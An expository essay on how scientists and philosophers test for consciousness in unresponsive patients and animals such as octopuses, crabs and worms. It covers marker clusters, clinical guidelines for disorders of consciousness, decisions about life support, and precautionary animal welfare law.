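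A category with a hidden nature of this sort is called a *natural kind*. Dirt is not one, because anything that looks and behaves like dirt is dirt. If consciousness is a natural kind, researchers can look for features that occur together more often than chance, so that one can be predicted from another. For example, if two unrelated markers each appear in 30 percent of recordings, they will appear together in about 9 percent. If two markers that common appear together in 25 percent, something probably links them.

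One candidate marker of consciousness uses a puff of air to the eye. After a tone has been paired with the puff enough times, people blink at the tone alone. They can learn this without noticing the connection if the puff comes while the tone is still playing. If a short silence separates the tone from the puff, healthy people seem to learn only when they are aware of the connection. Shea and Bayne suggest trying both versions on vegetative patients. If the patients who learned across the silence were also the ones who followed commands in the scanner, and they lost both abilities during sleep, the two markers would begin to form a cluster. Sleep also changes alertness, so researchers would still have to separate the effects of alertness from those of consciousness.

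A sceptic might reply that researchers choose all these markers because they accompany verbal report, so the markers can only show that someone could report. In *Methodological Encounters with the Phenomenal Kind*, Shea (2012) answers with an analogy to water. People first identified water as a liquid, but once they knew its underlying nature, they could also recognise water that was not liquid. Similarly, a brain measure could eventually reveal consciousness in someone who has lost every means of reporting it.

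Whether a cluster test works for an octopus depends on why the features cluster in people. Bayne and Shea consider several possible causes. One is a way of processing information, which a very different brain could share. Others are the electrical behaviour of neurons and the way human brains develop. If either of these is the cause, the same abilities in an octopus could have another source. According to *Insect Consciousness*, cluster tests make sense for insects only if different structures can support consciousness. Someone who equates consciousness with particular brain regions would have no reason to accept them.

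Shea and Bayne themselves think the method would be extremely difficult to apply to octopuses. They are more hopeful about patients, because patients inherited their brains from the same recent ancestors as healthy people. "Consciousness" may also turn out to cover several loosely related things rather than a single natural kind.

### Three invented tests

Bayne and colleagues turned this idea into a procedure that starts with healthy adults, then moves to patients and infants, and then to more distant groups. Three invented tests with made-up results show how it would work. In the *pupil test*, the subject's pupils must widen when a familiar tune goes wrong. In the *gap test*, the subject must learn that a tone predicts an air puff after a silence. In the *brain test*, the brain's response to a pulse must be complex. Researchers first try the tests on healthy adults who are awake, and on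 others under anaesthesia who later report no experience.

| Test | Passes among 100 awake adults | Passes among 100 anaesthetised adults |
|---|---|---|
| Pupil | 90 | 5 |
| Gap | 80 | 5 |
| Brain | 95 | 5 |

All three tests look good, so researchers give them to 100 unresponsive patients. The patients cannot report, but the researchers can check whether the tests agree. Suppose that 30 patients pass the gap test, 34 pass the brain test, and the two results match in 90 patients. Chance alone would produce about 56 matches. Of the 34 patients who pass the brain test, 17 also pass the pupil test, as do 33 of the 66 who fail the brain test. That is half of each group, so the pupil test's results are unrelated to the brain test's.

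Perhaps drugs and brainstem injuries affect the pupils whether or not the patient is conscious. Researchers would trust the pupil test less, both in patients and in healthy adults, where it may have measured only alertness. If the gap and brain tests also agreed in infants, whose brains are immature rather than damaged, researchers would trust both more.

The researchers then turn to animals. A monkey passes both remaining tests, which is encouraging because its brain is so similar to ours. An octopus passes the gap test but fails a version of the brain test adapted to its anatomy. If the starting probability is 20 percent and the tests make independent errors, the conclusion depends on which tests still work in octopuses:

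| Tests that work in octopuses as they do in people | Probability that the octopus is conscious |
|---|---|
| Both | 17% |
| Only the gap test | 80% |
| Only the brain test | 1% |
| Neither | 20% |

Bayne and colleagues recommend asking first whether the failed test suits the subject, and then which test is more likely to be wrong, given each test's record in that group and neighbouring ones. This advice is useful for studying monkeys, but the octopus's close relatives, squid and cuttlefish, provide no such record because their consciousness is just as uncertain.

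Adding different kinds of evidence helps somewhat, because different tests are less likely to share errors. Crump and Birch consider the case for octopuses stronger because it combines behaviour, such as avoiding a place linked to injury, with a large brain lobe involved in learning and memory.

### Which minds are close to ours

The procedure needs a measure of how close each group is to healthy adults. Brown, Paul and Birch, in *To test the boundaries of consciousness, study animals*, object that nobody has defined this distance. A coma patient has a human brain, but a monkey is awake and active, and it isn't obvious which is closer. Bayne and colleagues had acknowledged the difficulty, writing that one could compare cognitive abilities, brain physiology or evolutionary descent, and that some measures might put an adult octopus closer to healthy adults than a newborn baby is.

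Brown and colleagues would include a wide range of animals from the start. Active animals can take far more tests than an unresponsive patient, and clusters are easier to find when researchers can give many tests to many subjects. The tests could cover planning, judging one's own uncertainty, weighing feelings in a decision, and dreamlike sleep, which in octopuses comes with changes in skin pattern. Critics may say such tests measure learning or memory rather than experience. Brown and colleagues answer that the perturbational complexity index faces the same problem, since it might track wakefulness, sleep and coma rather than experience.

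In *Animals and the iterative natural kind strategy*, Bayne, Seth and colleagues (2024) replied that they had never put animals last. They had grouped our close animal relatives with unresponsive patients and infants. However, the caption of the chart that prompted the complaint gave a provisional order of validation in which animals came after patients and infants, so the misunderstanding is easy to explain.

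They also defended starting with people. Researchers associate rapid-eye-movement sleep with experience only because people have reported their dreams. Even "a wide range" of animals would leave some out, so Brown and colleagues also need a ranking. Otherwise they would have to count every animal as conscious, including placozoans, which are tiny, flat animals with no neurons.

The reply shows that some ranking is hard to avoid, but it doesn't include one. The two proposals are also more compatible than the exchange suggests. Animal studies can show which abilities occur together, but not whether the cluster reflects consciousness or only intelligence or alertness. To find that out, researchers have to run some of the same tests on people who can report what they experience.

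### Whether a general test needs a theory

The neuroscientist Christof Koch holds that no general test for consciousness is possible without an accepted theory of it. The best argument for his view is that human data alone cannot show which differences between species matter for consciousness. Branding's *Can a marker approach exclude?* discusses an example from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel. Suppose human consciousness involves features X, Y and Z, and a snail has slightly different versions of them. The snail cannot tell us whether its versions are close enough for it to be conscious.

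Branding compares the problem to studying bottle openers. Someone who has only seen corkscrews might wrongly conclude that every opener needs a screw, when some work by pumping air under the cork. Anyone can test an opener by trying it on a bottle, but researchers seem to need a general theory of consciousness to know which animals are conscious, and to need to know which animals are conscious to build that theory.

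Researchers who hold different theories of consciousness could study the same octopus and disagree about which of its features count as evidence. Supporters of global workspace theory look for attention, working memory and the combination of information from different senses. Supporters of integrated information theory doubt that such functions are relevant and look at physical structure instead, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains.

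Even an accepted theory of consciousness might not be enough to test animals. Negro and Mudrik, in *Testing for consciousness beyond consensus cases*, point out that most theories come from research on humans. A snail might have a workspace with fewer parts and different functions, and we could not tell from the human version of the theory whether that was enough for consciousness. Koch may be right that a *general* test needs a theory, but more limited tests can be useful without one, just as doctors diagnosed and treated hepatitis C before anyone had identified the virus.

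The philosopher Jonathan Birch takes a middle path between relying on a full theory of consciousness and relying on none. He assumes only that perceiving something consciously makes certain tasks easier. In people, these seem to include learning across a gap in time, quickly reversing a learned rule and linking information from different senses. Researchers can look for the same group of abilities in animals. Branding objects that consciousness might have different functions in different species, just as keratin forms scales in reptiles and fur in mammals.

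As a safeguard, Negro and Mudrik suggest relying only on similarities that help explain consciousness or that consciousness helps explain. Scientists used this kind of reasoning to work out that sound travels in waves, from its resemblance to waves in water. But Negro and Mudrik leave open how much similarity is enough, which is the main question for octopuses.

### Doubts about behaviour without words

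Joseph LeDoux and the animal welfare scientist Marian Stamp Dawkins doubt that behaviour without words can show experience. Dawkins wrote in 2012 that the explanatory gap is as wide as ever, and that "all the wanting in the world will not take us across it". Blindsight and the recordings of language processing under anaesthesia are the best support for this caution. If a human brain can process this much without reported experience, similar behaviour in a rat may not involve experience.

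The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that such sceptics usually question the evidence rather than deny that animals are conscious. LeDoux calls human consciousness unique only in its most advanced form, awareness of oneself as someone with a past and a future. He considers the simplest form plausible in other mammals.

Even in humans, people accept evidence of consciousness other than verbal report. Few would deny that babies have experiences, though babies cannot report them. Shea and Bayne also discuss split-brain patients, in whom surgeons have cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain. These patients usually deny seeing a picture shown on their left, but they use it to guide sensible actions without the coaxing that people with blindsight usually need. Shea and Bayne take this spontaneous use as a sign that the patients see the picture consciously, though a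 strict defender of verbal report would disagree.

Nobody can observe an animal's experience directly, so it is hard to know what a bat's experience is like. But we could still learn whether a bat has any experience if experience explains some behaviour besides speech. In 1890 the psychologist William James gave a reason to think that it does. Harmful things such as burns tend to hurt, while things we need tend to feel good or at least neutral. If pain and pleasure had no effect on behaviour, natural selection could not have matched them to our needs. His argument makes it reasonable to look for signs of experience in behaviour, but it doesn't show which behaviours are reliable signs of it, so the sceptics' doubts about particular experiments remain.

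### Assuming that every animal is conscious

In 2024 the philosopher Kristin Andrews proposed that researchers assume all animals are conscious and study *how* they are conscious. Her main example is *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long with 302 neurons. *What If We Assumed That All Animals Are Conscious?* (Quaid, 2025) quotes her evidence at length. The worms have sensors for harmful stimuli, and morphine changes how quickly they respond to heat. Their brain combines information from several senses. They learn from tastes, smells and temperatures, and when hungry enough they will cross a harmful area to reach food.

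Birch and colleagues, who wrote the London School of Economics report on octopuses and crabs, explained the last result as one reflex suppressing another. Even without that result, Andrews says the worms meet four of the report's eight criteria, and three are enough for "substantial evidence" of sentience. One of the four is doubtful, because it requires learning beyond simple conditioning and much of the worms' learning looks simple, but the other three would still be enough.

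In *New paper in Mind & Language*, Andrews sees three possible responses. Researchers can accept that the worms are conscious, reject these particular markers, or stop using markers to decide which animals are conscious. She chooses the third, and thinks that only a secure theory can settle the question. In her view, assuming in the meantime that all animals are conscious would encourage the research needed to build that theory. Quaid reports that Andrews also points to fluent language models as a sign that conversation, a classic marker of consciousness in people, is not enough by itself to show consciousness in nonhumans.

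Andrews's proposal is a working assumption that later evidence could overturn. She writes in her *New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness* that further study might show that some species are not conscious. One strength of the approach is that it counteracts a bias in what people study. Researchers who assume that fish feel nothing are unlikely to look for a difference between conscious and unconscious perception in fish.

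The assumption is less helpful for interpreting the results. Measurements of how worms learn and respond to morphine would be the same whether or not the worms felt anything, so they would describe the worms' cognition either way. A theory built on the premise that worms are conscious also couldn't later serve as independent evidence that they are.

### When a marker is missing

Todd Feinberg and Jon Mallatt reached the opposite conclusion about roundworms such as *C. elegans*. The worms do not seem to weigh benefits against drawbacks or give themselves painkillers, and Feinberg and Mallatt took this as evidence against consciousness. Branding calls this the *symmetry* view, which holds that missing markers can show an animal is probably not conscious. Andrews and Schwitzgebel hold the *asymmetry* view, that markers can be evidence of consciousness but their absence is not evidence either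 way.

Taken literally, the asymmetry view conflicts with basic probability. The probability before a test is a weighted average of the probabilities after each possible result. If finding a marker would raise it, failing to find the marker must lower it. But the drop may be tiny, as two invented markers show for an animal whose starting probability is 20 percent:

| Share of conscious species with the marker | Share of unconscious species with it | Probability if found | Probability if missing |
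|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.1% | 83% | 19.7% |
| 90% | 10% | 69% | 2.7% |

The presence of the first marker is excellent evidence of consciousness, but its absence is almost no evidence against it. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how common the markers are among conscious species, and nobody has measured this.

If consciousness has the same function everywhere, an animal that clearly cannot perform that function probably isn't conscious. Members of Birch's group reason this way when they say that sentience is unlikely if good research shows that most of the indicators are absent. If the markers instead come from human intuitions, they may work like a metal detector that finds gold but misses titanium, in Branding's comparison. People may fail to recognise a mind in a spider or a whale because its body moves so differently from ours. In either case, a marker counts as missing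 only if the animal has been tested for it. Nautiluses, for example, have a low count mostly because few studies have been done on them.

Some features might count directly against consciousness, and the philosopher Michael Tye suggests that having only about 300 neurons is one of them. Andrews replies that nobody knows what kind of nervous system consciousness requires. According to Branding, Birch thinks the only way to show that a missing brain structure doesn't matter is to find people who lack it and still have experiences. Some people who lack a cerebral cortex may have experiences.

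### Cortex or brainstem

The neuroscientist Brian Key argued in 2016 that fish do not feel pain because they lack the brain architecture that produces pain in humans. Blindsight gives his argument some support, since it suggests that deeper parts of the brain can guide behaviour without experience. A fish, which has no layered cortex, might likewise respond to injury without feeling pain.

A structure that is necessary in a human brain may not be necessary in a fish. Human vision may have come to depend on the cortex after our ancestors separated from those of today's fish. Crows also manage complex tasks without a layered cortex, although their results are evidence of access to information rather than of experience.

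In 2007 the neuroscientist Bjorn Merker argued that the upper brainstem, which includes the midbrain, can support a basic form of consciousness. This region combines information about the surroundings and the body's position and needs, so that the animal can choose what to do next. On his view, the cortex makes experience much richer but is not needed for it.

Merker's most striking evidence came from children with *hydranencephaly*, a condition in which most of the cortex is destroyed before birth and replaced by fluid, while the brainstem largely survives. He spent a week with five of these children, aged ten months to five years, and their families. The children smiled, laughed and cried in appropriate situations, and preferred certain people, toys and tunes. In 1999, Alan Shewmon and colleagues had described four children with almost no cortex who could tell familiar people from strangers.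 Doctors would probably diagnose an adult patient who reliably did these things as being in a minimally conscious state.

These observations are important but leave several doubts:

- Some cortex usually survives, mostly towards the back of the brain. Merker replied that the children often hear better than they see, although more of the visual cortex than the auditory cortex tends to remain.
- He and the families watched the children in everyday life, without the blind testing that exposed Clever Hans's cues.
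- A brain that develops without most of its cortex may organise itself differently from one that loses its cortex later. The children therefore do not show that a vegetative adult with an intact brainstem is conscious.
- LeDoux could say that smiling and crying, like defensive reactions, do not require experience.

Marshall Devor and Mark Baron make a separate case that pain may arise in the brainstem. Electrical stimulation of the cortex in awake patients hardly ever causes pain, and damage to the cortex rarely eliminates it. Pain may instead depend on many cortical areas together, so that stimulating or removing one of them makes little difference.

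Andrew Barron and Colin Klein extended the midbrain argument to insects in 2016. They proposed that the vertebrate midbrain supports experience by modelling the animal's moving body in the space around it. Parts of the insect brain do a similar job, so they concluded that insects can have experiences too. They found no sign of such a model in nematodes such as *C. elegans*, so they exclude these worms, which Andrews would include.

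The argument for insects claims first that a midbrain is enough for experience in people, and then that a different structure that does the same job is enough in insects. The children are relevant only to the first claim. They matter more for fish, whose midbrain has the same evolutionary origin as ours. If the children are conscious, the lack of a layered cortex is no longer a good reason to deny that fish feel pain, though showing that they do would take other evidence. Octopuses have neither a cortex nor a vertebrate midbrain, so the argument for them would still depend on whether a very different brain can do the same job.

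## Deciding how to treat patients and animals when tests disagree

Doctors have to decide whether to give pain relief to a patient who cannot communicate, and governments have to decide whether to protect crabs, long before anyone can settle whether the patient or the crab is conscious. How much evidence each decision needs should depend on how much harm would come from wrongly assuming consciousness or wrongly ruling it out.

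### The cost of each mistake

Suppose an unresponsive patient with a broken leg has a 10 percent chance of being conscious and, if conscious, is in severe pain. A painkiller would prevent that pain, which we count as 100 units of harm, but would make the patient drowsier, which we count as 5 units whether or not the patient is conscious.

| Choice | Cost if conscious (10%) | Cost if not conscious (90%) | Expected cost |
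|---|---|---|---|
| Give the painkiller | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Withhold it | 100 | 0 | 10 |

Giving the drug is the better choice, although the patient is probably unconscious. A precaution is worth taking when the probability of consciousness times the harm it would prevent is greater than its downside. Here, that probability must exceed 5 ÷ 100, or 5 percent.

The units are invented, and different values can change the answer. If drowsiness would set back the patient's rehabilitation or hide signs of awareness, its harm might be 20 units, and a 10 percent chance would no longer be enough to justify pain relief. Hawkins, who works in palliative care, thinks doctors should strongly consider pain relief for all patients with disorders of consciousness, whatever a scan shows. She also says they have to weigh it against alertness and rehabilitation, and revisit the decision over time.

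A brain test helps with this decision only if its result could move the probability across the threshold. If the threshold is 5 percent and the probability is already 10 percent, the doctor would give the drug without a test, and a positive result would not change that. A negative result from a command test with 38 percent sensitivity and a 5 percent false-positive rate would lower the probability to about 7 percent, which is still above the threshold. The doctor therefore has no reason to wait for a scan before treating the pain.

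### What the guidelines tell doctors to do

*European Academy of Neurology guideline on the diagnosis of coma* (Kondziella, Bender and colleagues, 2020) describes a 27-year-old woman whose tests disagreed. Thirteen weeks after a brain haemorrhage, six bedside examinations found only reflexes. A scan of her brain's energy use showed low activity in the right hemisphere but nearly normal activity in much of the left. Her perturbational complexity index was 0.38, above the cutoff of 0.31. A year after the haemorrhage, she was severely disabled but showed signs of minimal consciousness at the bedside. She may have been conscious when she was tested, or her brain may only have been capable of recovering.

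Under the European guideline, doctors classify a patient at the highest level of consciousness shown by the bedside examination, EEG or brain imaging. The woman's complex brain response would therefore outweigh all six examinations.

The US guideline is more cautious. *Practice guideline update recommendations summary* (Giacino, Katz and colleagues, 2018) bases the diagnosis on repeated bedside examinations. Doctors *may* add brain imaging or EEG if the findings stay ambiguous or something such as severe muscle stiffness interferes with the examination. When a brain test suggests awareness that the bedside examination has missed, the full guideline suggests examining the patient more often and delaying any cut in rehabilitation, but it does not tell doctors to change the diagnosis.

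The US panel found too little evidence to recommend or reject routine brain tests. Most vegetative patients test negative, so the tests would rarely change a diagnosis. The panel also considered the link between a positive result and consciousness unclear. A British guideline, also from 2020, is stricter and restricts the advanced tests to registered research. In *The importance of instrumental assessment in disorders of consciousness* (2022), Magnani, Barbadoro and colleagues suggest that money and equipment may explain part of the difference. The United States had 38.1 MRI scanners per million people, and the United Kingdom had 6.1. They admit this is speculation. The three panels also selected and graded the studies differently.

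The American Academy of Neurology reaffirmed the US guideline, *Practice Guideline Update Recommendations* (2018), in July 2024. Neither it nor the European guideline seems to have been revised in 2025 or 2026. The closest thing to an update is a 2025 report for intensive-care doctors by Bodien and colleagues, which offers expert advice but is not a formal guideline. They write that nobody has yet standardised or validated the command tests for routine use, and that most hospitals lack the expertise to analyse them. Hawkins's statement that many professional societies now recommend routine testing goes further than the US guideline, and the European panel only weakly recommends considering such tests.

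### The European rule of taking the highest result

The European rule protects patients who can pass only one kind of test. It also gives every test another chance to be wrong. Suppose that 150 of 1,000 unresponsive patients are conscious, and that each of three tests has a sensitivity of 40 percent and a false-positive rate of 5 percent. If the tests make independent errors, the results depend heavily on how many positives doctors require:

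| Rule | Conscious patients found | Conscious patients missed | False positives | Share of positives that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test only | 60 | 90 | 43 | 59% |
| Any of three tests | 118 | 32 | 121 | 49% |
| At least two of three | 53 | 97 | 6 | 90% |

Taking the highest result nearly doubles the number of conscious patients found and nearly triples the false positives. Combining real tests would help less, since a patient who is asleep or has aphasia may fail all the command tests for the same reason. The meta-analysis by Gorenshtein and colleagues shows the same pattern in published studies, with higher detection when patients had more EEG sessions and lower detection when researchers set stricter thresholds. Those trends alone cannot show how many of the extra positives were correct, but patients who tested positive went on to improve more at the bedside, so the positives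 cannot all be errors.

Kondziella and colleagues argue that a patient who follows commands only in a scanner should count as conscious and not as a "false positive". They are right that a bedside examination, which depends on movement, cannot overrule a genuine response in the scanner. But doctors use a statistical test to decide whether there was a response, and some published EEG rules flag a response in more than a fifth of recordings made when nobody gave a command. The European rule would be safer if it admitted only tests with a known, low false-positive rate.

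The rule also gives very different findings the same label. In one study that Giacino and colleagues cite, 13 of 41 vegetative patients had a brain scan compatible with at least minimal consciousness. The brain's sugar use was high enough in 12 of the 36 patients in whom it was measured, but only 3 of the 28 patients asked to imagine an activity showed a response. Most of the new diagnoses would therefore rest on sugar use, which is weaker evidence of understanding than following a command.

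Massachusetts General Hospital's *Ethical Implications of Neuroimaging That Detects Covert Consciousness* also points out that if the highest result determines the diagnosis, a patient who has had no fMRI or EEG has not been fully examined. So two patients in the same condition could get different diagnoses because only one lives near a research hospital.

Doctors can require more evidence for some decisions than for others. A single positive result is reason enough to talk to the patient, explain procedures and treat possible pain, since these do little harm if the result is wrong. Doctors would do better to have two tests that agree before telling a family that the patient understands them.

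### Deaths after the withdrawal of life support

Decisions about life support are much harder to correct. Giacino and colleagues cite a study of severe traumatic brain injury in which 32 percent of patients died in hospital. Of those deaths, 70 percent followed the withdrawal of life support, or about 22 for every 100 patients admitted. A patient's hospital predicted withdrawal better than their age, pupil reactions or ability to move.

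Aubinet and colleagues give a starker figure: four of five patients with acute disorders of consciousness die after withdrawal of life support. Taken literally, this is hard to reconcile with a study in which about two thirds of patients left hospital alive, although other causes of coma, such as cardiac arrest, are often deadlier. The figure would fit that study better if it were the share of *deaths* that follow withdrawal.

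In the studies that Bodien and colleagues reviewed, doctors and families made 30 to 80 percent of decisions to withdraw life-sustaining treatment within 72 hours of the injury, when sedation may still be hiding awareness. If doctors stop treatment because they expect a bad outcome, the patient dies, and the death then looks like evidence that such patients do not recover. Statistical models suggest that some of the patients who died would have recovered if treatment had continued.

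Recovery can take years. In one study of 50 patients who had been unconscious for about 11 months on average, ten regained consciousness between 14 and 28 months after injury. Because of such cases, the US panel replaced the term "permanent vegetative state" with "chronic vegetative state". Most people who recover this late still depend on others for daily care.

Waiting can also do harm. A patient may survive in a condition he or she would have found unacceptable, and relatives may spend years providing care. Bodien and colleagues suggest a *time-limited trial*, in which doctors and family continue treatment for an agreed period and then reassess the patient. This is a sensible compromise when the chance of recovery is unclear, because death is irreversible and doctors can still stop treatment later.

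### What a positive test says about recovery

In Claassen's 2019 study, patients with an EEG response to commands were about three times as likely as those without one to be partly independent after a year. But Hawkins estimates that about 60 percent of patients with cognitive motor dissociation (CMD) do not regain partial independence, and that 15 to 30 percent never regain consciousness that others can observe. Bodien and colleagues also cite at least two studies of acute traumatic injury in which CMD did not predict outcome.

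A positive test is therefore a good reason not to withdraw treatment early on the assumption that the patient is unconscious, but doctors cannot use it to promise a recovery. The command tests miss most people who can follow commands at the bedside, so a negative result is a poor reason to withdraw treatment.

Doctors and patients may also disagree about what counts as a good recovery. Researchers classify some outcomes as "unfavourable" even though many patients with those outcomes rate their quality of life as average or better. Nobody has yet shown how often patients with CMD go on to live a life they find acceptable.

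### Suffering and the patient's own wishes

Evidence of consciousness can count for or against continuing treatment. The parents of Karen Ann Quinlan, a young American in a vegetative state, asked for doctors to disconnect her ventilator, partly because they feared she was suffering. The New Jersey Supreme Court allowed it in 1976, after the neurologist Fred Plum had testified that she had lost her "cognitive sapient" functions, meaning that she had no thinking mind. His testimony helped her parents' case, although their fear assumed that she might feel something. If a scan had shown that she was conscious, some people would have seen a stronger reason to keep her alive and others a more urgent reason to let her die.

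The decision then depends on what the patient would have wanted. Bodien and colleagues describe two standards for relatives who decide on a patient's behalf. If they know the patient's values, they should choose what the patient would have chosen, even if they would choose differently for themselves. If they don't, they should weigh the likely benefits of treatment against its pain and the disability that may follow. The patient's earlier statements are important but not always final, because people's views can change after an injury. Many people with locked-in syndrome rate their lives more highly than outsiders expect.

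Asking patients questions through a scanner or an EEG interface rarely settles how to treat them. Hawkins notes that informed consent requires a person to understand risks and alternatives, which is difficult when the patient can only answer yes or no and tires quickly. If an interface identifies three out of four answers correctly, nobody should end a patient's life based on a single "yes". The answers could still guide smaller choices, such as whether to turn on music, and give the patient back some control.

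CMD does not show that a patient is suffering, because command tests measure understanding and effort. A patient can pass one while comfortable or fail one while in pain. The usual bedside scale for pain, the Nociception Coma Scale-Revised, relies on visible reactions, so it can miss pain in a patient who is paralysed. The US panel advises doctors always to assess and treat pain, and to be cautious about concluding that a patient feels none. The 2026 article *The Meaning of Pain in the Clinical Management of Patients* reports that doctors still assess these patients' pain too little and often undertreat it.

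Hawkins thinks that doctors concentrate too much on physical pain. A conscious patient who cannot move may be frightened or lonely, with few of the distractions that help other people cope. Hawkins would extend this concern about existential distress to every patient with a disorder of consciousness. That seems too broad for patients in a coma, because dreading the future requires memory and thought that a bare sensation of pain does not. But some of the measures she recommends, including music, comfortable surroundings and the voices of relatives, are so easy to provide that even a small chance of loneliness justifies them.

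### A realistic possibility of consciousness in animals

Kristin Andrews, Jonathan Birch and the philosopher Jeff Sebo launched the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness in April 2024. More than 500 researchers had signed it by mid-2025, according to Scientific American's *The Secret to Understanding Animal Consciousness May Be Joy*. The signatories see strong scientific support for consciousness in mammals and birds, and at least a "realistic possibility" of it in all other vertebrates and many invertebrates, including octopuses, crabs and insects. They hold that it is irresponsible to ignore such a possibility in decisions that affect the animal.

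A realistic possibility is much less than proof and may be well below 50 percent, though the Declaration gives no number. Sebo says in the interview that even a rough estimate, such as "low" or "medium", can help people decide how to treat an animal. He also mentions starting from a neutral position instead of presuming, as Andrews does, that animals are conscious. The starting point matters less for practical decisions than it might seem, because a 10 percent probability can justify a minor precaution even if everyone agrees that the animal is probably not conscious.

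The standard also applies to the experiments that produce the evidence. Injecting an octopus with acid to test whether it feels pain will hurt it if it does. Sebo suggests that researchers rely more on past studies and on animals already injured in the wild, and look for signs of pleasure, such as play.

In 2017, Birch proposed a precautionary rule for animal welfare law. He argued that uncertainty about sentience should not be a reason to postpone cost-effective protection against serious harm. Under his rule, one well-conducted experiment finding one credible indicator of sentience in one species would be enough to protect its whole order, a large group such as the decapods (crabs, lobsters and shrimps).

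That rule, like the European guideline for patients, lets a single positive result decide the matter, so every further experiment adds another chance of a false positive. The London School of Economics report that Birch later led set a stricter standard, with eight criteria and a grade for the evidence on each.

The British government widened the scope of its Animal Welfare (Sentience) Bill after receiving that report. The resulting 2022 Act covers all vertebrates other than humans, octopuses and their relatives, and decapods. It set up a committee that can report on whether ministers have properly considered how a policy affects animals' welfare. The minister responsible must reply to Parliament within three months but does not have to follow the committee's advice. The Act does not ban boiling lobsters alive. Because it directly requires so little, the uneven evidence about some decapods,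 such as certain little-studied shrimps, was not a strong reason to leave them out.

### Whether a low bar has a stopping point

Critics of precaution object that a low standard of evidence sets no clear limit on which animals to protect. By Andrews's count, a worm with 302 neurons meets four of the eight criteria, more than the three that lobsters meet with high confidence. Large numbers make the problem worse. If each of a million mites has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being able to suffer, harming them all does as much expected harm as harming 1,000 mites that certainly can. People who always acted on such calculations might spend most of their effort on the animals they understood least.

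Birch's reply, developed in his 2024 book *The Edge of Sentience*, is that when an animal meets the standard, people are obliged only to consider precautions proportionate to the risk, not to give it any particular level of protection. He also requires enough evidence to identify what might harm the animal and to design a remedy. If there is too little evidence, the animal becomes a priority for research. He would have panels of ordinary citizens, advised by experts, judge which precautions are proportionate, because that judgement involves values as well as science.

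This appeal to proportionality works well for measures that impose little burden. For example, the London School of Economics team recommended that people stun crabs and lobsters electrically before killing them, and that shops stop selling them live to untrained customers. Two people who put the chance that crabs feel pain at 10 percent and 80 percent could both accept these recommendations. The appeal is weaker for measures that impose a large burden, such as ending crab fishing, where the decision may depend on which of them is right.

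### Different standards for patients and animals

There is good evidence for some of the differences in how people treat patients and animals. Healthy human brains support consciousness, so the same sign makes consciousness more probable in a patient than in a crab.

It also makes sense to judge patients individually and animals in groups. Vegetative patients may have quite different injuries, so a positive scan in one is little evidence about another, whereas healthy crabs of the same species have nearly the same nervous system. Extending a result from one species to thousands of other decapods, as the 2022 Act does, is a bigger step and relies more on precaution.

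Relatives can also consider what a patient valued in the past and whether he or she would have refused treatment. Nobody can consult an octopus's earlier wishes, so people have to rely on its present interests and on what it chooses or avoids.

The evidence does not justify treating patients and animals so differently when the probability of consciousness is the same. Suppose that a crab, like the patient with the broken leg, has a 10 percent chance of being conscious, that boiling it alive would cause 100 units of harm if it is, and that stunning it first imposes a burden of 5 units. As with the painkiller, the expected harm is 10 units, which exceeds the burden and favours stunning. Someone who counts a crab's pain at a tenth of a human's would need the chance of consciousness to be more than 50 percent before stunning was justified. That person may have moral reasons for the discount,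 but those reasons do not come from tests of consciousness.

Intelligence can affect how much a patient or animal is harmed. A person who understands a diagnosis can dread the coming months, and a crab presumably cannot. But a baby cannot either, and doctors still give babies pain relief during surgery.
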